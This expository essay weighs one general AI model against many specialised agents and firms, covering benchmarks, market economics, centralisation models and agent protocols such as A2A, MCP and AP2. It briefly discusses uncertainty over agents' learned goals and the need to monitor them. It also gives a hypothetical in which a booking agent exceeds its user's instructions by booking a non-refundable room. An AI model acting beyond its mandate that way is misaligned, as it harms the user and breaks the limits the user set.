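A developer can also give several models the same question and combine their answers. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged open models in layers, with each model reading all the answers from the previous layer. On a test in which another model judged answer quality, their system scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4 Omni, then one of OpenAI's leading models. This looked like strong evidence that a varied group of weaker models could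 beat a stronger one.

Li and colleagues tested whether the variety of models was responsible. In a two-layer version of the system, combining answers from six different models scored 59.1%, while combining six answers from the strongest of those models scored 65.7%. Repeated answers from one model differ enough to be worth combining, and none comes from a weaker model.

The specialists in the earlier table gave a similar result. Of 13 blends, the best averaged 60.0% over the three tests, while six answers from the best model for each test averaged 62.7%. The second figure assumes we already know which model suits each test, so it is evidence for good routing as much as for repetition. A single answer from the right model averaged 61.7%, which also beats every blend. In this experiment, the benefit of having different models came from choosing the right one for each test, not from averaging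 their answers.

Kim and colleagues found much the same when they combined stronger and weaker models in teams for web research. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams of only the strong model. Decentralised mixed teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats the choice between one well-funded agent and many cheap ones as a mathematical problem. A simplified version shows what the answer depends on. Suppose agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and an agent with compute x has an edge over a coin toss that grows in proportion to x^β. A total budget B pays for B/x agents. If they err independently, the accuracy of the majority depends on each agent's edge times the square root of the number of votes:

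x^β × √(B/x) = √B × x^(β − ½)

With the same total compute, it is better to have fewer agents with more compute each if β is above ½, and more agents with less compute each if β is below ½. With β = 0.25, for example, quadrupling each agent's compute multiplies its edge by 1.4 but leaves a quarter as many votes, which halves the square root of their number, so the group gets worse. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so extra votes help less than this formula implies. Votes from models that make different mistakes would help more, if the models are about equally good.

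### Two theoretical cases for combining

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue for such differences. They rely on Lu Hong and Scott Page's theorem that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals on a sufficiently hard problem, because where one member gets stuck, another with a different method can carry on. They also argue that diverse groups keep unpopular ideas alive. For decades, most doctors blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, while a few dissenters kept working on the bacterial explanation that turned out to be right. A group can also include both cautious and bold members, whereas it is hard for a single researcher to be both.

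In their view, asking one model to criticise itself doesn't provide this kind of diversity, because it has the same gaps when reviewing an answer as when writing it. A "mixture of experts", a common design in which a single model activates different parts of its network for different inputs, doesn't provide it either, because all the parts learn together towards one objective.

Singer and Garzino Demo's argument is plausible for open-ended research, which benchmarks with known answers hardly test. Its weak point is the expectation that AI groups will replace the friction of human teamwork with manageable and often negligible computational overhead, because Kim and colleagues measured large overheads. Hong and Page's model also assumes that members recognise a better solution when someone finds it, which is reasonable for a shorter delivery route but much less so for a new theory of ulcers.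 Diversity does not necessarily require many suppliers either. Singer and Garzino Demo list random variation and different assigned perspectives as useful sources of diversity, and one model can provide both.

*Position* makes a stronger claim, that specialised agents have an exponential advantage over a single learner. Its derivation compares how quickly each reduces its errors as training data grow. Leaving out constants, the errors are

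single learner: N^(−1/D)

specialists: K × N^(−1/d)

N is the number of training examples and K is the number of specialists. D is the number of dimensions of the whole problem, roughly how many independent quantities describe its inputs, and d is the largest number of dimensions that any one specialist handles. Because d is much smaller than D, the specialists' error eventually falls much faster than the general model's as N grows.

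The specialists may need a lot of data before they beat the single learner. With D = 20, d = 5 and ten specialists, a million examples give an error of 0.50 for the single learner and 0.63 for the specialists. With a billion examples, the error is 0.35 for the single learner and 0.16 for the specialists.

The result depends mostly on its assumptions. The derivation supposes that real tasks divide into separate regions, each simple in itself, and that a nearly perfect router identifies the region each task belongs to. The single learner has to discover everything without this structure. But real neural networks can learn structure from data, and a large network can treat a legal question differently from a chemistry question without anyone dividing it into agents. The derivation also splits the training data among the specialists and assumes that none of them benefits from what the others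 learn, which leaves out Ngo's point about shared faculties.

*Position* then adds routing mistakes, which become more common as the number of agents, K, rises. It concludes that total error is U-shaped, falling at first as agents specialise more and then rising as routing mistakes increase. This is sensible, but the formula does not establish it. The term that should fall as agents are added is proportional to K, so it rises unless each extra division also makes the tasks simpler. The paper is best read as describing the conditions under which specialists would outperform one general model, and experiments are needed to show whether those conditions hold in practice.

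### The general models of late 2026

The experiments above mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, and single models can now do a much wider range of tasks. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* presents one model as leading in computer use, web browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in unfamiliar games, where players must work out the rules and the goal for themselves.

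Researchers now also test whether language models can control robots. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, had language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, keeping only its own notes and code, and was then tested in new rooms and lighting.

Robotics is still one of the clearest cases where a specialist system helps. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies risky abilities of AI models, found that general models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. The general model interprets the instruction and the surroundings, while the controller keeps the robot upright. These jobs run at different speeds and need little information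 from each other, so little is lost in the handover between the two systems.

Two premises of the patchwork hypothesis now look dated. When Tomašev and colleagues set it out, they wrote that no single model had come close to convincingly combining the abilities that general intelligence requires, and that most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. GPT-6 Astra's range makes the first premise much harder to defend, and the 500,000-line translation described earlier was a far longer job than the second allows. Such a project can use many copies of a model at once, so it doesn't show that teams are unnecessary, but the agents in those teams are no longer limited to an hour or two of work.

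Long projects still expose weaknesses. R&D World describes research agents that worked for six days with budgets of $3,000. They reviewed literature, wrote code and ran experiments capably, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and struggled to use reviewers' comments. Reviewers rejected their papers. An independent critic with the power to stop a bad project might have helped. Adding specialists in coding or literature search probably wouldn't have helped much, because the agents could already do those things.

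The hypothesis's premise about cost has held up better. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*, GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol. It uses fewer tokens than the older model to get similar results on a general index, but the savings don't offset the higher price.

### Where each design wins

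One general model gives better results when each step depends on the details of earlier steps, as in writing a long argument or crafting an item in a game. It is also the better choice when it already does the job well or when requests are hard to classify. A team of agents does better on work that divides into parallel parts, such as financial research, if a single agent still fails often and somebody can check the results. Adding a specialist system helps if it has something the general model lacks, such as a trained robot controller, and the router can identify the requests that need it. When several models could answer the same question, using repeated answers from the best one usually works better than blending answers from different models, unless the others are about as good and make different mistakes.

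Teams start at a cost disadvantage. If a centralised team needs three times as many tokens for each success, its tokens must cost less than a third as much for the team to be cheaper. GPT-5.6 Sol costs 40% as much as GPT-6 Astra, so a team using it would still cost more for each success than Astra alone.

A cheaper arrangement is to try a small model first and call the large one only when a test shows that the answer is wrong. This saves money whenever the small model's price, as a share of the large one's, is lower than the small model's success rate. A request with 3,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs 8 cents on GPT-6 Astra and 3.2 cents on GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol succeeds 80% of the time, trying it first lowers the average to 4.8 cents, not counting the test. OpenAI owns both models, so a customer could save this much without using a second supplier. An outside firm with an equally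 reliable model at 1 cent could reduce the average to 2.6 cents, as long as the cost of connecting to it didn't cancel the extra saving.

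## What pushes AI supply toward few firms or many

An outside firm that charges 1 cent per answer can stay in business only if it sells enough answers to cover the cost of building its model. That cost is one of several factors that affect how many suppliers a market can support. Economists have studied most of these factors in older industries.

### Lumpy tasks and giant firms

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson read the dispute between Drexler and his critics as one about task lumpiness, the degree to which one large system does a group of tasks more efficiently than several separate ones. Translating a contract and checking it for errors are fairly lumpy, because both require the same close reading. Translating contracts and scheduling lorries are not. (Innovation lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances, is a separate matter.)

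Hanson compared the expectation of one dominant AI with an older prediction about capitalism. Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry, and the monopolists to merge into a few firms that ran everything. Many people found this plausible, but most scholars today don't think even unregulated firms would grow so large. Hanson thought people who worry about AI were ignoring this record. He also noted that the old fear was about market power, collusion and the corruption of governments as well as efficiency. An industry can therefore become concentrated even if its tasks are not lumpy.

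How far this history applies to AI depends on why firms stopped growing. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, collect the usual explanations: people communicate slowly, they know more than they can put into words, and they may slack off when nobody is watching. AI agents could exchange information almost instantly, and developers could try to design them not to slack off. Hadfield and Koh also stress that developers can't be sure what goals their agents have learned, so the monitoring problem may not disappear. But if agents did most of the work of managers and staff, these limits would be a much weaker guide to how large firms can grow.

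### Making or buying

A firm can do a task itself, or buy it from another firm if Coase's costs of using the market are low enough. The economist Oliver Williamson later identified three features of a transaction that affect this choice. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) applies them to software.

Whether a firm buys a service or produces it itself depends most on asset specificity, which means how far an investment is useful only to one customer or supplier. A shipping company can buy translation from many suppliers, but it might also want a model that predicts delays from its own port records. Once a supplier has spent a year building this model, the company could demand a lower price because nobody else wants it, or the supplier could demand a higher one because a replacement would take another year. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and common ownership of the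 two businesses avoids it. The other two factors are uncertainty, which makes contracts harder to write, and frequency, since a firm that needs a task every day can more easily justify a department for it.

AI agents could make buying cheaper. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that agents might learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies this to firms that sell complete AI products for law or accounting. Customers used to buy the whole bundle because connecting separate parts was expensive. If an agent can connect them cheaply, customers will pay less for the bundling and more for the parts that remain hard to assemble.

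Some costs of buying will probably fall less than others. *The Headless Firm* (2026) notes that the systems holding a company's main records are costly to replace, even if agents can easily buy everything around them. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that somebody must be able to defend a decision made with AI. If one supplier's orchestrator hires another supplier's agent to reject a loan application, the bank still has to explain the rejection, so it may prefer to keep the work where it can inspect each step.

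AI could also make it cheaper to organise work inside a firm. Whether firms do more in-house or buy more from others depends on whether this cost falls further than the cost of using markets. Suppose a job costs the same to do anywhere, but buying it adds $30 in searching and negotiation, while doing it in-house adds $40 in management, so the firm buys it. If AI cuts the search and negotiation cost to $15 and the management cost to $8, the firm brings the job in-house, even though buying it has also become cheaper.

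The shift from many firms to a few might be abrupt. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge their capabilities or split them up. As it becomes less costly to keep different capabilities in one firm, and as similar capabilities become valuable in different markets, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones working across many industries. General AI models could bring about both conditions at once. Hadfield and Koh caution that a large firm need not have market power, since it may face other large firms in every market it enters.

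Klotz reports that an index of software companies' shares fell by about 25% in the first quarter of 2026, amid fears that customers would use coding agents to write their own programs. He considers these fears overstated for most kinds of business software, because running, maintaining and updating a program commonly account for 60–80% of its lifetime cost. He adds that a firm that writes software with a coding agent owns the code but still depends on an outside AI supplier. If a thousand companies replaced their accounting software this way, they could all become customers of the same model developer.

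### Fixed costs and the size of the market

A fixed cost is the same however much a firm produces. For an AI model it is mainly the cost of training. The average cost of a unit of output is

average cost = F/q + c

where F is the fixed cost, q is the quantity and c is the cost of running the model for one more unit. As q grows, F/q shrinks, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost.

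Suppose a specialist model costs $10 million to build and $0.50 per million tokens to run, while renting a general model costs $4 per million tokens. The specialist saves $3.50 per million tokens, so it pays for itself after about 2.9 trillion tokens ($10 million ÷ $3.50 per million tokens).

| Tokens processed | Specialist's average cost per million | General model's price per million |
|---|---|---|
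| 1 trillion | $10.50 | $4.00 |
| 2.9 trillion | about $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 10 trillion | $1.50 | $4.00 |
| 100 trillion | $0.60 | $4.00 |

The insurer that sorts 10,000 letters a month would use about 120 million tokens a year at 1,000 tokens a letter. It would need almost 24,000 years to reach the break-even point, so it should not build this model for itself. A supplier could serve many insurers at once, but it has to leave its customers some of the saving. *The Reverse Big Push* states the supplier's condition:

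(price − running cost) × lifetime use ≥ training cost

*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) uses this condition for a developer that sells one model to firms in many regions. At a price of $2 per million tokens, the specialist's supplier earns $1.50 on each million and needs to sell 6.7 trillion tokens. That is one year's business from about 56,000 such insurers, which is probably more than it could find. Fixed costs therefore allow specialists in large fields such as programming, but usually only a few in each.

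The buyer's break-even point moves as the technology changes. If the general model's price fell to $1, the break-even point would rise to 20 trillion tokens. If the specialist could start from an open-weight model and spend only $2 million on further training, the break-even point would fall below 0.6 trillion.

Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, has taken this second route. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, it built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and used 85% of the compute budget for its own additional training. Cursor could afford to specialise partly because Moonshot had already paid to develop the base model. Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6, a general model from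 early 2026. It roughly matched newer general models on coding benchmarks, although one of the benchmarks was Cursor's own.

Cursor also had a hold-up problem. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes the company as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, which left it little freedom to set its own prices. A firm in that position might build a model even if renting were slightly cheaper.

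For general models the fixed costs are far larger. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models had been multiplying by about 2.4 each year. Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* that rising costs push a market towards monopoly, because a market that stays the same size can support fewer and fewer developers. Market growth has the opposite effect, and they could not tell whether costs or the market would grow faster.

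Suppose customers pay AI developers a total of $60 billion a year above running costs, and staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year. That margin can support at most six developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier grows 2.4 times a year, it reaches about $138 billion per developer after three years. If the total margin doubles every year, it reaches $480 billion, enough for three developers. If it triples every year, it reaches $1,620 billion, enough for eleven. Competition would reduce the margin, so the real numbers would be lower, but the market could still support more developers over time only if the margin grew faster than the cost of staying at the frontier.

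*The End of the Foundation Model Era* predicts that open-weight rivals will weaken the advantage of high spending. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched an OpenAI reasoning model at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Such figures can understate the cost of entry. Korinek and Vipra point out that estimates of training compute usually count only the final run, not the trial runs developers need before it.

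### Sharing a base, and learning from users

Economies of scope exist when one firm can supply several products more cheaply than separate firms could. Korinek and Vipra distinguish the cost of pre-training a general model from the much smaller cost of fine-tuning it for each use. If pre-training costs $1 billion and fine-tuning costs $10 million for each of ten fields, one developer can serve all ten for $1.1 billion, while ten firms that each pre-train their own model would spend $10.1 billion in total.

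If the ten firms rent or download a shared base, however, the total is again $1.1 billion. Economies of scope are therefore a strong reason to expect few base models, but only a weak reason to expect one firm to own everything built on them. Whether one firm does depends on the terms the base's owner sets for sharing it.

Compute and talent reinforce the advantage of the largest developers. Korinek and Vipra explain that researchers prefer employers with enough chips for ambitious experiments and work better alongside other strong researchers, so a newcomer has to pay extra to hire them away. A newcomer with enough money could still enter. xAI, founded in 2023, had one of the three highest-rated language models within 17 months.

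Data from users could create a different kind of advantage. A developer with more customers learns faster and its better product attracts still more customers, much as a company with more self-driving cars learns faster. Korinek and Vipra doubted that this loop was as important for language models as for online platforms, because user data was not the main source of improvement. They also cited work by Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can catch up if the returns to extra data fall quickly enough. For example, a plant-disease service may learn much less from its millionth correction than from any of its first thousand.

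Agents might strengthen the loop. When an agent completes a job, it leaves a record of what worked. Its developer can train on that record and copy what is learned to every other agent. Hadfield and Koh think the gains from this could continue for longer than those from the older practice of using data to predict demand, where returns diminish. This kind of training was still new when they made that forecast, but the forecast is a reason to expect fewer suppliers for long tasks than for simple questions.

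In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a firm that builds an application also learns to adapt the AI model it uses more effectively, which makes it reluctant to switch. If its experience carries over to other models, the developer finds it harder to keep the firm as a customer. Test cases usually carry over, but tricks for avoiding one model's peculiar mistakes do not.

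### Hayek's argument from local knowledge

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that much of the knowledge an economy needs never exists in one place, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that a firm can collect it by paying enough. He was opposing proposals for a planning board that would set prices and production targets. He accepted that a group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he thought knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" was just as valuable. For example, a shipper knows which steamer will sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about an opportunity that may soon be gone.

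Hayek argued that a planner cannot get this knowledge from statistics, because statistics lump together things whose differences in location and quality may matter for a decision. Conditions also change every day, so some facts would be out of date by the time a central office had gathered them. He concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide.

That person also needs some information about the rest of the world, which prices provide in compact form. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and a manufacturer on another continent uses less tin or switches to a substitute without hearing about the mine.

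Hayek's argument favours many AI suppliers wherever a good service depends on knowledge that a distant developer can't obtain. The Porto freight firm that knows which papers its customs office will query is a modern version of his shipper. The firm keeps its advantage only as long as that knowledge stays with it.

### When central ownership becomes more efficient

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens to Hayek's conclusion if AI can collect local knowledge and use it centrally. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the managers of two cafés. Either the chain owns both cafés or each manager owns her own.

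Ownership matters because no contract can cover every future event. A manager in a café chain who spends months learning what her neighbourhood likes to eat has to bargain with the chain over the profits afterwards. If she owns her café, she can earn something even if the bargaining fails, but if the chain owns it, she may be left with nothing and so has less reason to make the effort.

Let v be the extra value from a little more effort when one manager works with headquarters and they have only her café. Two numbers then describe the business:

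- The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which the value of that effort rises when headquarters directs both cafés together. It is at least 1.
- Local autonomy, α, is the share of v that the manager could realise with her café but without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that each party's share of the profit equals what it adds on average, across all the orders in which the three could join the business. There are six such orders. The manager joins last in two of them, so a third of her reward reflects her value to the complete group, whoever owns the cafés. In one order she joins headquarters alone. In the other three, headquarters has not yet arrived, and she has only what she can earn by herself. Leaving out the part that is the same in both cases, her reward for the extra effort is

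chain owns the cafés: λv/6

managers own the cafés: v/6 + αv/2

The chain's ownership gives her the stronger incentive if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying by 6 gives

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés, so if the condition holds, central ownership encourages everyone to invest more. That extra effort makes the whole business more valuable, because each party has to share the gains from its effort and so invests too little under either arrangement. Central ownership can still be better when the condition fails, if headquarters' work matters much more than the managers'.

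If v = $12, λ = 2.5 and α = 0.4, the condition holds because λ is above the threshold of 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.2. The manager's reward is 2.5 × $12 / 6 = $5.00 if the chain owns the cafés, and $2.00 + $2.40 = $4.40 if she owns her own café. With α = 0.6, the threshold rises to 2.8, which is above λ, and owning her café would give her $5.60.

These figures assume that headquarters can run a café without its manager's knowledge. Suppose instead that a café earns nothing without that knowledge, and the manager can't pass it on. When headquarters bargains with one manager, owning the second café doesn't help it, because only the other manager knows how to run that café. The first manager's reward loses the multiplier and falls to v/6, or $2.00. If she owned her café, she would still get $4.40. Headquarters has the same incentive either way, so local ownership is better whenever α is above zero, which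 matches Hayek's conclusion.

AI can reverse it again by turning the manager's knowledge into something headquarters can own. Cameras, sales records and transcripts of conversations might show which customers want oat milk and how rain affects lunch. The chain can then own both the café and the knowledge needed to run it, so the multiplier and the condition λ > 1 + 3α apply again. The condition may still fail, however. For two bookshops that gain little from joint direction, λ might be 1.1, and the condition would fail for any α of 0.04 or more.

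Headquarters also has to make use of what it collects. With N cafés, of which it can process information about only K, the sufficient condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For 100 cafés with α = 0.4, the threshold is about 5.6 if headquarters can handle 25 cafés and 1.4 if it can handle all 100. With λ = 2.5, headquarters would need to handle at least 57. AI raises this number, K, by reading more material at once and finding the relevant records faster.

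Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge several limits. Some knowledge may be hard to collect, particularly about rare cases and physical skills. Signals take time to travel, so a Mars rover has to make many decisions itself. People may also insist on human judges or pilots, and laws may restrict mergers or the pooling of data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical limits to affect a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

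The model has no prices, so it leaves out much of Hayek's case. It compares two ways of owning a small group of assets whose owners bargain directly. Thousands of independent AI firms could also coordinate by buying and selling, which may be cheaper than either arrangement.

### What the evidence supports so far

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest examples come from shops. In the 1980s, the Mrs. Fields cookie chain built a system that sent each store instructions on when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said the company had taken decisions away from the stores. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock and how much.

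Concentration has also risen in the wider economy. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Across the private sector, the average share of the top four firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invested heavily in information technology grew, mainly in sales rather than staff.

This evidence shows that computers can support centralisation, but it fits the model only loosely. Mrs. Fields and Walmart moved decisions between levels of a company, while the model is about who owns the assets. The statistics also reflect other changes, such as mergers and the spread of out-of-town stores, and most of them predate modern AI.

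More recent evidence distinguishes between using AI and developing it. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) summarises a study of several member countries by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Firms' adoption of AI that predicts or classifies was not associated with rising market power. However, where a few firms held most of the AI patents, sales were also more concentrated and firms' markups over cost grew faster. The patent finding is a correlation, and large firms may file more patents because of their size, but together the results suggest that concentration among developers need not spread to their customers.

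Large firms may still have an advantage as users. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that American public companies in the top 5% by revenue for their industry and year were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. Yet among adopters, larger companies used it less per employee. Almost all the companies in the sample were fairly large, so the results can't show whether small firms are falling behind.

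### Knowledge can move outwards too

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter, Goldfarb disagrees with them about where unwritten knowledge is found. In a franchise, he argues, a manual already sets out many of the local procedures, while the knowledge that is hard to write down is often at headquarters, among the people who understand marketing and supply chains. If AI makes that knowledge available to everyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain.

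Goldfarb adds that AI lets one person do work that once needed a department. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on innovation problems. Platforms such as Shopify also let many small sellers share payment and delivery tools while making their own business decisions. His argument depends on wide access to capable AI, which he thinks competition among developers and open models could provide.

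Brynjolfsson and Hitzig partly anticipated this. They accept that knowledge could move from headquarters to local managers, but they think central ownership would still prevail where coordination brings large gains and managers can do little alone. In the model, Goldfarb's restaurant owner has a higher α because AI raises what she can earn without the chain. If α rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the threshold for two restaurants rises from 2.2 to 3.1. AI might also raise λ, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

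It probably matters whether the knowledge is general or specific to one firm. Any restaurant owner can learn the principles of pricing from a language model, so a chain can't keep charging much for those, but she can't learn from the model what the chain pays its coffee supplier. The chain can also decide what to record and who may see it, which its managers usually can't, so making knowledge transferable helps whoever controls the records.

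The same applies to firms that sell AI services. A leading developer is like the headquarters, and the Porto freight firm is like a local manager. If the firm runs its customs agent on the developer's model and lets the developer train on its records, it may be helping a future competitor. If it keeps those records private, or runs an open-weight model on its own machines, cheap general ability raises its α and makes it easier for the firm to stay independent.

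### Rules that favour large firms

Hanson thought anyone worried about very large AI firms should first remove the policies that encourage large technology firms. He listed four: incentives to form patent pools, fixed costs of complying with regulation, taxes and rules that apply to exchanges between firms but not within them, and the lack of common carriers in new network industries.

In a patent pool, firms license their patents to one another as a bundle, which can leave outsiders at a disadvantage. The OECD's finding that patents are concentrated is consistent with this problem, but it doesn't show whether the holders pool their patents. Secrecy looks like the more important barrier for general models, and patent reform would do little about unpublished methods. Korinek and Vipra describe how developers shared their designs fairly freely until late 2022 and then largely stopped.

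Compliance is a fixed cost. A $2 million safety audit costs 0.2 cents per request for a service that answers a billion requests, and 20 cents for one that answers ten million. Klotz expects businesses to keep buying software for heavily regulated work, because a vendor can spread the cost of compliance over many customers. This supports Hanson's point for AI services in medicine or finance. Rules for base models can work differently. The EU's AI Act imposes additional duties on models above its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so those duties fall mainly on developers that can already afford enormous training runs.

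Data protection rules, for example, treat exchanges between firms more strictly than exchanges within them. A hospital group that owns an AI developer may find it easier to use patient records than a hospital that has to send them to an outside firm. Korinek and Vipra argue that restrictions on transfers, such as those in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, can strengthen the firms that already hold the most data and encourage mergers with them. The EU's Digital Markets Act counters this by requiring the largest platforms to keep some data separate even within their own corporate groups. A hospital that runs an open-weight model itself also has less reason to merge, because it doesn't have to send its records to another firm.

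Common carriers, such as railways, have to serve all customers on similar terms. Without such a duty, a developer that sells both a model and its own applications might give rival applications slower service or later access. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) shows in a formal model how this could be profitable, even if the developer never sets its prices below cost. The paper assumes one dominant supplier, but three large ones were selling model access to businesses in April 2026. A customer that one of them treats badly can switch to another, unless switching is expensive or all three favour their own applications. Korinek and Vipra suggest borrowing rules against unfair discrimination from electricity regulation. Moonshot's open weights gave Cursor a partial substitute for such rules, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could withhold the weights.

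## Protocols, routers and marketplaces that connect AI services

A small supplier can build a cheap, reliable service and still fail because customers' agents never find it. Its chances depend partly on protocols, the shared rules for how programs exchange messages, and partly on who controls the agent that chooses the service.

### One booking, step by step

Suppose Ana asks her personal agent to book two nights in Porto for less than $300, with the option to cancel. One company owns the agent, another owns the hotel, and a third handles the payment.

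The agent first has to find hotels. Clicking through websites as a person would is slow and fails when a site changes its layout. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, is more direct. A hotel's own agent publishes an Agent Card, a short machine-readable profile of its identity, its abilities and the organisation behind it. Nie and colleagues use these cards in Holos, where software finds and indexes cards across the network, so nobody has to add each new agent by hand. But suppliers write their own cards, so a hotel with noisy rooms could advertise them as quiet.

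Next, the hotel needs to know whose agent is calling and what it may do. At present most businesses either block an agent or let it sign in as the customer, with all the customer's powers. The Personal Agent Protocol adds levels of access between these two. In the hotel example on its website, any agent may search for rooms. Once Ana has signed in on the hotel's own page, her agent may see her reservations, and it may book a room if she approves. The sign-in uses OAuth, an established standard that lets a program act on an account without learning its password. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) names eight companies that are developing the protocol, including Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents. According to Neely's *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (2026), a first specification was due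 only in late October 2026, so few businesses can be using it yet.

AI agents can use shared protocols to pass requests to other services. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect models to tools and data. A hotel's MCP server, for example, lists its tools, such as "check availability", and the information each one needs. The agent supplies the dates and receives a list of available rooms and their prices. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is better suited to work that takes several exchanges, because the receiving agent can ask questions and report progress without revealing how it works.

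Google developed A2A and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software, in June 2025. Anthropic developed MCP and gave it to a new fund within the same foundation that December. MCP is more established, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all adopted it during 2025. Holos takes its tools from a collection of over 8,000 published MCP servers, many of which may have hardly any users.

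When the hotel's agent reports that it has made the booking, Ana's agent should check. A2A has a standard way to mark a task as completed or failed, but the mark comes from the agent that did the work. Ana's agent can look up the confirmation number and compare the dates, price and cancellation terms. A translated contract has no confirmation number to look up, so the buyer has to pay for a second opinion or trust the translator. This probably favours well-known suppliers.

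Payment has the most competing standards. Moraru (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Protocols*, compares five of them.

| Protocol | Backers | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe | Completing a purchase inside a chat |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google and Shopify | Connecting agents to shops, from product search to checkout |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | Proving what the customer authorised |
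| Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) | Visa | Helping shops to recognise legitimate agents |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | Letting approved agents pay by card |

AP2, for example, can add digital records called mandates to an ordinary card payment. Ana signs a mandate that allows her agent to spend up to $300 on a cancellable room in Porto. A second mandate fixes the exact room and price. If someone later disputes the payment, the bank can compare the two.

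Suppose Ana's plans change, and she discovers that her agent booked a non-refundable room. The mandates show that the agent exceeded its instructions, but they don't determine who pays. The rules for reversing card payments mainly address fraud and sellers who fail to deliver, whereas this hotel supplied what the agent ordered. Neely makes a similar criticism of the Personal Agent Protocol, which can determine who gets access but not who is responsible for a mistake. Standards for assigning that responsibility are less developed than those for any other step in the booking.

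### Why common standards help small suppliers

If each of five personal agents needs a separate connection to each of 1,000 hotels, 5,000 connections have to be built. With a common standard, each agent and each hotel connects once, for a total of 1,005 connections.

The saving matters most to small firms. Suppose each connection costs a hotel business $3,000. A family hotel with a yearly profit of $60,000 would spend a quarter of it on connecting to all five agents separately, but only 5% on a single common connection. A chain with 500 hotels could build the five connections once and use them everywhere, for $30 per hotel. The standard therefore saves the family hotel $12,000, but saves the chain only $24 per hotel.

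Rival standards cancel part of this saving. If the five agents used four different standards, the family hotel would again pay $12,000. BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined the Personal Agent Protocol, even though Bret Taylor, who leads the work at Sierra, also chairs OpenAI's board. An intermediary such as Shopify can support several standards on its merchants' behalf. The merchants then depend on the intermediary, but they may prefer that to building four connections themselves.

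### Who chooses the hotel

A standard lets Ana's agent reach the family hotel but gives it no reason to recommend the hotel. People who do their own searching see a page of hotels and might pick the sixth. If an agent shows only its first choice, the other hotels gain nothing from being connected.

Meta's Muse, a personal agent that books, buys and negotiates for its users, became available in September 2026. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up in about six weeks. A quarter of them use it daily, most commonly for shopping, and the average purchase is over $200. Basic use is free for consumers, and Meta plans to charge businesses when Muse helps them make a sale.

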